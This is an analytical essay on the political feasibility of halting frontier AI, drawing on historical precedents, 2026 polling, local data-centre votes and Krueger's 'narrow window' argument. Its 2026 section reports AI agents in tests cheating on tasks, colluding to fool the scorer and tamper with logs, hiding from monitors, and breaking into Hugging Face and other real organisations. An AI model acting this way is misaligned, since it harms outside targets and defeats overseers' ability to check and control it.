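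Berg doubted in 2004 that the same approach would work for newer controversies. The scientists of 1974 raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before entrenched opposition formed. He thought later disputes involved economic self-interest and conflicts of values that a conference could not resolve. The problem of economic self-interest applies strongly to AI. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also raised an alarm about their own work, but by then their companies were competing for enormous sums.

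The norm against heritable genome editing has had to last much longer. Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants, and by 2015 many countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. That year the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to attempt such a pregnancy before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with the aim of making the children resistant to HIV.

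He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined scientist with a small team could break the norm against implanting edited embryos, and that the ethics reviews meant to stop him had failed. But scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No rush of imitators followed. The norm may have survived partly because there was little demand for edited embryos, since parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead.

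### What governments could and could not stop

Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner against the wishes of the president, the manufacturers and the labour unions. The government was paying Boeing to develop the plane, and according to HistoryLink, airlines had ordered 122. Opponents objected to its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere. In 1970 the House approved more money, but the Senate refused. In March 1971 the House also turned against the plane, by 215 votes to 204, and a week later the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. President Nixon lobbied undecided senators until the vote but still lost 17 Republicans, according to Time's *How the SST Died*.

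Six House members or three senators could have reversed the result in their chamber by switching their votes, and the House had voted the other way only months before. Anyone who called the cancellation infeasible in 1970 would have had good evidence. But the aircraft's opponents had a large advantage over opponents of frontier AI. The project needed new public money, so the aircraft's opponents only had to block a bill. Opponents of frontier AI would have to pass a bill, because private investors pay for its development.

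The United States stopped work on its airliner while its rivals carried on with theirs. Britain and France built Concorde, and the Soviet Union built the Tu-144. Americans had little reason to regret the decision, because neither aircraft was a commercial success. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. If the rivals' aircraft had been very profitable, Congress would have come under pressure to start again. A country that halted AI alone would face the same pressure if foreign companies kept improving and selling their models.

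The Biological Weapons Convention included rivals from the start. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, banned them for every country that joined but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work inside civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

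In the philosophers' terms, the Soviet government never tried to keep the treaty, so the case is weak evidence of how hard a ban is for governments that do try. It is better evidence about relying on promises. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. This is the lack of assurance that Wiens describes, and inspections might have reduced it. An agreement on AI would face the same problem, though a data centre full of advanced chips is harder to disguise than a laboratory. The treaty still had some value, since the American programme did end and most members appear to have kept their word.

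### A majority that did not get its freeze

The nuclear freeze had far more public support than any of these halts. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn ten states and dozens of cities and counties held referendums on a freeze, which won in nine of the states. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

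Congress was slower and more cautious. In August 1982 the House rejected an immediate freeze in favour of one that would begin only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that this version was close to President Reagan's position. The House approved a freeze in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the resolution was not binding. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had added a clause to cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution.

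Reagan's officials took the nuclear freeze campaign seriously enough to organise a group from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to oppose it. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence of this. In 1983 he proposed a missile shield, which gave worried voters another way to imagine being safe. He won re-election in 1984 against a Democratic Party that had put the freeze in its platform, and he never negotiated a freeze.

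Voters could pass a referendum supporting a nuclear freeze, but getting one required both chambers of Congress or a willing president, and then the Soviet Union. Support of 72% in a poll also doesn't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. The freeze failed because the American government never tried it, so nobody found out whether the two countries would have kept to one.

Wittner thinks the campaign eventually succeeded. Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in late 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had reduced their arsenals. The campaign probably helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met its leaders and said that the peace movement had influenced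 him. But it is hard to say how much, because Gorbachev also had an ailing economy to rescue, and the cuts might not have happened under another Soviet leader. Campaigners for a halt to AI could hope for a similar delayed effect only if they thought the halt could wait ten years.

### Technologies that societies resisted

Five cases are too few to show what usually happens. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has looked for more. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied in detail.

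- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. American safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
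- Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose, might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Researchers did not run one until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

These cases weaken the claim that people always build anything valuable enough. AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, particularly when regulators enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would risk its reputation as well as a fine. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. Opponents also cite the same memorable disasters for decades, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident or the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. But it is unclear whether these events cause opposition or just give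 existing opponents an example to use.

A norm that depends on scientists can also disappear quickly. Research on geoengineering was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with the field in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so its collection cannot show how often attempts at restraint fail. Its longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes human genetic engineering and biological weapons, but only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. AI Impacts also has a more basic doubt about the three cases it did study, because no particular person or company may have been much tempted to go ahead. Cooling the planet would be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge the world for it. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more if its vaccine had arrived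 a month earlier.

### What made restraint last, and how AI differs

In most halts that held, someone controlled something developers could not do without. The NIH controlled grants, Congress controlled the airliner's budget, and ethics boards can refuse permission for a medical trial. The freeze campaign had public support but controlled nothing that weapons builders needed. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips. A government that restricted them would not need every researcher's agreement.

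The people who stopped also tended to lose little by stopping. AI developers, by contrast, already earn revenue from AI and expect far more, so they have the motive and the money to fight a halt. None of the five technologies in the table had comparable commercial value when people tried to stop it. Recombinant DNA produced a large industry, but only after its moratorium.

AI also has far more people working on it than gene splicing had in 1975, when about 150 scientists at one conference could speak for the field. But the number of organizations that could break a halt matters more than the number of researchers. Only a few companies can currently train a frontier model, while many fertility clinics could probably have attempted the embryo editing that He Jiankui did. If training becomes cheaper, more organizations will be able to break a halt.

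A halt on AI might also need to be more complete than past halts. He's experiment affected a few children, and the world survived the Soviet weapons programme. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a halt that most countries respected could still fail to prevent the danger, though it could delay it if those most able to build such a system stopped.

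Nuclear power is the closest thing to a precedent for halting an established industry. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided after Fukushima in 2011 to close all its reactors. Both countries gave up working plants that companies had spent heavily to build. But they could buy electricity from other sources, and neither had to fear that a neighbour with reactors would dominate it.

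## What the public wants, and how strongly

A pause on advanced AI is now almost as popular in the United States as the nuclear freeze was in 1983, with 68% support in one survey from September 2026. But far fewer people choose to stop AI when a poll also offers the option of slowing it down, and many supporters of a pause may not care enough to base their vote on it.

### The pace of development

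Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% called the pace "about right" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). When Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about a slowdown the same month, 55% called it good, 13% called it bad, and about a third said neither.

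Americans already felt this way three years earlier. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, and found that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). By February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later, yet AP-NORC's September figure is only one point higher than Pew's. Pollsters' results differ too much to reveal a small change, since an Economist/YouGov poll in May had already put the share at 71%, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported. But there is no sign that the summer's incidents caused a large change.

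Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI than they did in 2023. In that year's poll, three in four members of each party believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In late 2024, however, 56% of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). President Trump's support for the industry may have made Democrats more suspicious of AI. If so, their trust could recover under a Democratic president.

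People who say AI is moving too fast may want different things done about it, though most seem to want regulation. Rutgers found in August 2026 that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In March, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Among registered voters, 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2026). Someone could give the cautious answer to all these questions and still oppose a halt.

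### Slowing down or stopping

CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about slowing or stopping AI development on September 16–18, 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow it, but very few want to stop it completely.

Other pollsters have asked about a halt more directly and found much more support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, asked about an immediate pause. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that the AI Policy Institute had YouGov ask 1,118 Americans in September 2023 about preventing superintelligence. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would halt advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence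 permanently, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

| What people were judging | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI or stopping it completely | CBS News/YouGov, 2026 | Most would slow it; very few would stop it |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 2023 | 63% in favour |
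| A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, 2026 | 68% in favour, 25% against |

The same people could give all these results without contradicting themselves. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 want AI development to stop, 55 want it to slow down, 25 are happy with the current pace and 10 want it to go faster. A pollster who offers all four choices will report that 10% want to stop. If another pollster asks only whether they support a pause, the 55 who want a slowdown may well say yes, since they have no other way to express their concern. That pollster would then report 65% support for a pause.

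A yes-or-no question shows how many people would accept a halt, while a question with several options shows how many prefer one. Politicians need to know both. If Congress had to choose between a pause and nothing, most voters might be content with the pause. But its opponents can always propose something milder, as opponents of an immediate nuclear freeze did in 1982, and many of the same voters might prefer that.

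In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and almost two-thirds backed an immediate pause. At least a third must therefore have backed both, although development cannot continue slowly while it is paused. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Others may have simply agreed with anything that sounded careful.

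Data for Progress's result also looks a little too high. It found that 63% of Republicans supported the pause and ban, but in AP-NORC's survey that month only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. A person who is happy with the pace of AI has no obvious reason to pause it. Data for Progress surveyed likely voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, which may explain part of the gap. The question may also have raised support by combining two policies, since someone who wanted only the ban on superintelligence could say yes to the whole bill.

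The condition "until safety is proven" probably also raises support for a pause. It makes a pause sound like a product recall, which ends when the manufacturer fixes the fault. But such a pause could last for decades, as Matthew Barnett feared. Pollsters could measure how much the possible length affects support by asking half their sample about a pause until safety is proven and the other half about one that might last twenty years.

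Support for preventing superintelligence may be sturdier, because it would take away nothing people already have. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, according to an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If a pollster asks these people about stopping "AI", some may wrongly think they would lose the chatbot they use at work.

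### When the question mentions China

Americans don't seem to see competition with China as a reason to hurry, although politicians who oppose a halt often argue that China would take the lead. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. An Axios Harris poll earlier that year asked a similar question without mentioning China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% wanted businesses to get AI right, even if that meant slower progress.

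The AI Policy Institute got similar answers in its own polls. In 2023 it presented the argument for beating China in five different ways, and Vox reported that a majority rejected it each time. The following year it found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and adversaries, so a voter who mainly feared China could have chosen it for that reason.

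Responses to AP-NORC's more neutral question support the same conclusion. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

But in all these questions, the alternative to racing was to be careful. A voter can want American companies to be careful and still expect them to stay ahead. The harder question is whether the United States should stop if China does not. Supporters of a halt would usually answer that China should be included, so a fair poll would ask about both a joint halt with inspections and a halt by the United States alone. The difference between the two results would show how much support depends on China's cooperation.

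The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from the 2024 poll that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people wanted something between a stop and free rein for the industry. This could mean that people dismiss a halt because they think it impossible, or that they prefer a middle course. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that people regarded advanced AI as inevitable but still wanted strong safeguards.

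### How many people fear extinction

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, and more saw a high risk of other harms.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
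| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of respondents, a large share, saw a high risk that AI will end humanity, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. But "high" has no fixed meaning. One person might call a 10% chance of extinction high because of what is at stake, while another might call it low because extinction probably won't happen. So we can't infer from the 33% how many people share the estimates that worry researchers. The figure is also consistent with the three in four who said in 2023 that AI could eventually threaten human existence, since a person can believe that something could happen without thinking it likely.

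Support for a pause must rest largely on concerns other than extinction. If 68% of people support a pause and 33% see a high risk of extinction, then at least 35% support a pause without seeing a high risk, which is about half of all supporters. The two figures come from different polls, so this is only a rough estimate. Many supporters may care more about jobs or distrust the companies, and a government could satisfy some of them by protecting workers while AI development continued.

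The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for its report on the AP-NORC poll. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he easily described his own highway full of them. His only picture of extinction came from *The Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone. After bringing up the film, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

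### Opinion in other countries

A lasting halt would need support outside the United States, but the available foreign polling is older and covers regulation rather than a halt. Axios reported in 2023 that 71% of people in a KPMG study of 17 countries considered AI regulation necessary, and that 62% of British adults in another survey wanted laws on the use of AI. Both results resemble American opinion.

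KPMG also asked whether people were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. In China 86% were, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. If the confidence is real, it could make the Chinese public more willing to accept a halt their government chose, and less likely to demand one the government had not chosen.

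### The votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the chips for training and running AI. Early reports counted 45 measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that by the next morning voters had passed 33 that restricted data centres, and another six looked likely to pass. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later counted 41 measures, with new limits or requirements winning in 40. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, in which tighter limits won 46 of the 47 votes decided. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

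Many of the measures people voted for were milder than some coverage suggested. They commonly applied only to facilities that would draw more than 25 megawatts of power, and some lasted only 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerated when it reported that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centres or halted all planned ones. At least six places did ban construction outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, passed their bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

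Voters who opposed data centres mostly had local reasons. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, who studied opinion across Ohio, found that people worried about electricity bills and the power grid and wanted their communities to control zoning (FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. National Law Review also lists water, noise and the loss of farmland. A voter with any of these complaints might oppose a warehouse or a steel mill just as firmly.

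The margins also overstate opposition among Americans as a whole, because the votes took place where opponents had already organised. Citizens started more than half the measures. Durkin's statewide survey in Ohio found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their own communities and 57% supported legal limits on large ones. Both are majorities, but they are about 20 points below the results in Urbana and Hubbard. However, about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, not just near their own homes, according to The Pulse of NH.

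A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the strain on the grid, and gives up mainly some tax revenue and jobs. Its residents can keep using AI from a data centre somewhere else. Under a national halt, voters would lose the benefits of more capable AI along with the dangers, so local votes against data centres are weak evidence that people would choose a halt.

The local votes on data centres are better evidence about whether people feel powerless. Voters restricted data centres even though Trump had warned that communities without them would become "backwards and poor". A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. National Law Review expects the new limits to make computing capacity slower and harder to add. If Katja Grace is right that one success leads people to demand more, support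 for national limits on AI should grow fastest in the places that have just voted for local ones.

### Whether voters would punish a refusal

Salience is how much attention people give an issue and how much it affects their votes, whichever side they take. It can matter more to a politician than the size of a majority. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district, and 68% support a pause while 25% oppose it, as in the Data for Progress poll. If 4% of the supporters would switch to a candidate because she backed a pause, she gains 2,720 votes. If 15% of the opponents would stop voting for her, perhaps because they work in the industry or own shares in it, she loses 3,750, so taking the popular side leaves her with 1,030 fewer votes. These switching rates are invented, but a poll that reports only support and opposition cannot rule them out.

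The best sign that AI now affects votes is a November NBC exit poll, reported by Engadget, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill could give the same answer as one who feared extinction. The poll also doesn't show how AI ranks against issues such as prices or healthcare, because people can call several issues major at once. To rank them, a pollster would have to make voters choose between them.

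Voters say they would punish politicians over AI regulation. Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants tighter rules for technology companies, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reported that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents in the poll would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI. Only about 15% of each group would be more likely to. People tend to overstate such reactions, because the question gives them one fact about a politician and no competing reason to vote for him. A politician who blocks all state regulation is also easier to condemn than one who supports regulation but refuses a halt.

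Voters can't easily punish a politician for refusing a halt if his opponent refuses one too, and many trust neither party on AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. This distrust also gives either party an opportunity to win voters, because neither has yet convinced most of them that it would handle AI better.

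Politicians already have more reason to fear voters over data centres than over a halt. Pew found that 58% of Americans disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes or communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit, and Sherrod Brown made opposition to them central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio. No comparable result yet shows that politicians lose votes by refusing a halt. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two imaginary candidates who differ on a pause, taxes, healthcare and party. If a candidate's position on a pause changed few choices, politicians could ignore the 68% without losing many votes.

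## Whether alarm would lead to stopping AI or to regulating it

Politicians may find it harder to ignore support for a pause if voters become much more frightened of AI. They could respond with a halt, but milder rules might seem a more natural first step. In "On the political feasibility of stopping AI", Krueger predicts that these rules would not satisfy people for long. He thinks there is a very narrow window between a society too calm to govern AI substantially and one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips looks moderate.

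### The narrow window, premise by premise

Krueger does not set out his argument formally, but it needs four premises:

1. Society is not yet upset enough to do anything substantial about AI.
2. It will become much more upset as people understand what is happening.
3. People who take the danger seriously will prefer stopping AI to milder policies.
4. They will want to get rid of the chips, not just restrict their use.

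Krueger spends most of the essay on the third premise. Many of the experts who fear extinction think AI will be wonderful if it doesn't kill everyone, but he doubts that the public sees it that way. Telling people that AI will take all the jobs, but that the companies have it under control, will not reassure them. Others fear mass surveillance, or a few people gaining too much power. Polls give him some support, since about half of those who back a pause apparently don't see a high risk of extinction.

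Fear of concentrated power can also be a reason to oppose a halt, because an agency that tracked every advanced chip would itself be powerful. One reader of the essay thought distrust of government was a major obstacle, especially when the AI industry seems to be the only healthy part of the economy. Another person saw distrust as a reason to prefer a stop, since stopping AI takes less skill than regulating it precisely.

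Krueger thinks people will trust "Stop AI" because it is simple. Other plans depend on details that only experts can follow, and a mistake could let a dangerous system through or give a central authority too much control. But a simple slogan can become a complicated law. The House attached conditions to the nuclear freeze, which was also a simple proposal, and a law against advanced chips would have to define "advanced".

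Krueger's remaining reason is that many people don't want humans to become obsolete. Safety tests can't resolve this objection, because an AI could pass every test and still leave people with nothing important to do. He admits that this attitude could change, and people who get used to each new system may stop objecting before they become alarmed.

These reasons make it plausible that frightened people would want AI stopped, but none of them is specifically about chips. A ban on training new models might satisfy most of these people.

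Individuals may also change their minds faster than a society does. Suppose alarm is measured from 0 to 100, and the levels at which people start to want the chips gone are spread evenly between 20 and 80. Within that range, every 6-point rise in alarm would persuade another 10% of the population. Politicians might feel they have to do something when 30% want the chips gone, but need 60% to pass a law removing them. Alarm would have to rise 18 points to get from 30% to 60%, and politicians would probably pass compromises in the meantime. If alarm rose by one point a month, this period would last a year and a half. If a disaster raised it by 30 points overnight, the country could skip this period.

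### Why a stop might be easier to keep

*Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* explains why Krueger wants to remove the chips. By "easier" he means that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He considers what would happen if the United States and China had already agreed to a policy, and sets aside the politics of adopting one.

If the agreement let some AI development continue, inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what people were doing with them. Most chips are in data centres, which are easy to spot. But while factories kept making chips, a country could divert some of them or build a secret factory. If a shipment was lost by accident, the other side would have to trust its rival's claim that it hadn't been diverted. The agreement could forbid further training but let people run existing models, and they could still make those models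 more capable by giving them better tools. Inspectors could restrict what people asked the models to do, but someone could split a forbidden task into permitted pieces.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counted as safe. No set of tests can show that an AI won't go rogue, and developers can design a system to fool particular tests. Each government would prefer tests that favoured its own AI.

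Krueger's best argument is that eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries more time to respond if one broke the agreement. If chips and models are still in use, a country can leave the agreement and immediately put them to forbidden uses. Its rival might have months to respond if the country had to train a new model, but only days or even seconds if the country could adapt an existing one. If nobody had the chips or factories, rebuilding the supply chain would probably take years, which would give diplomats time to prevent a war.

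A commenter objected that whether countries obey an agreement is as much a political matter as whether they sign it. Krueger replied that he was imagining a magic wand that could get any policy adopted but could not control what people did afterwards. This is a reasonable way to compare how long policies would last, but campaigners also have to get them adopted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the chips has a 2% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of lasting once adopted, while regulation has a 30% chance of adoption and a 20% chance of lasting. The overall chance of success is then 1.2% for removing the chips and 6% for regulation. If failed attempts did no harm, removing the chips would have to reduce the risk more than five times as much as regulation to be the better policy to campaign for. Krueger's claim about the narrow window is, in effect, that public alarm could raise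 the 2% very quickly.

### What happened in 2026

In March, Krueger (2026) wrote in Fortune that the warning signs were "no longer subtle" and that people should demand protection from AI companies and the government. A much clearer warning sign appeared four months later.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a July test in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. About a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and some of the agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but around 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on every task. But they expected the scorer to detect the cheating, so they spent the next five days working out how to fool it, and had some success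 in tampering with the logs of their own activity.

About 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because they believed it held the details they needed. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. OpenAI noticed only on July 19, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its own 122 test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a Meta model hacked another company during testing and Google's Gemini hacked three in May. Google disclosed the Gemini incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked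 about them.

The companies held back some of their work.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October date | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |
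| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | To raise its standards of safety and security |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new model for research on its successor's capabilities | 14 days | To keep automated research under human control |

OpenAI's largest planned training run had also been on hold in late August. During the September pause, the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.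 But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and said no incident had prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and security. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*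 proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### Whether the response counts against a narrow window

By December, alarm had led to partial measures but no halt. Nearly all the measures that slowed anyone's work were voluntary, and Washington had added investigations, bills and a voluntary accord. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that neither of the November 30 proposals would stop development. Anthropic released two new frontier models that same month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

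AI progress may have been no slower than in 2025 despite the delays. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks of a year and worked the other 46 at the doubled speed that METR estimated, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as before, and it actually delayed only one stage of one model. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public.

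This gradual response seems to count against Krueger, because people met a frightening event with half measures. His best defence is that they are still not frightened enough. Polls on the pace of AI barely moved after the attack, although half of Americans told YouGov in September they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the newsletter Platformer published *A big week for AI denialism*. Investors were not alarmed by the November delay either, and the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

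But Krueger's claim of a narrow window can't be disproved if any mild response is taken as proof that alarm is too low. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to measure alarm separately from the policies people support. They could ask which national problem worries people most, or how likely people think an AI disaster is in the next five years.

Employees of the AI companies are a partial test of whether alarm leads people to want a halt, because many of them are already alarmed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some want to halt training, while others think the problems can be fixed. There is also a debate about whether to keep future models for internal use. So these employees seem able to be alarmed without wanting a halt. But they like AI more than most people do, and many would lose money if it stopped. Krueger's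 reasons are mainly about the general public, who have not yet been as alarmed.

The position of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, fits a narrow window better. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes him saying "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. But he called the current fears a distraction and did not think they justified regulation. If he means this, he would go from leaving the companies alone to closing them, with little in between. He doesn't expect to have to close them, so the promise requires nothing of him for now.

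### What else alarm could produce

Alarm might also lead governments to restrict the release of AI models while companies keep developing them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and resumed frontier training within days. A ban on releasing dangerous models would protect the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping a model internal also means fewer outsiders can examine it.

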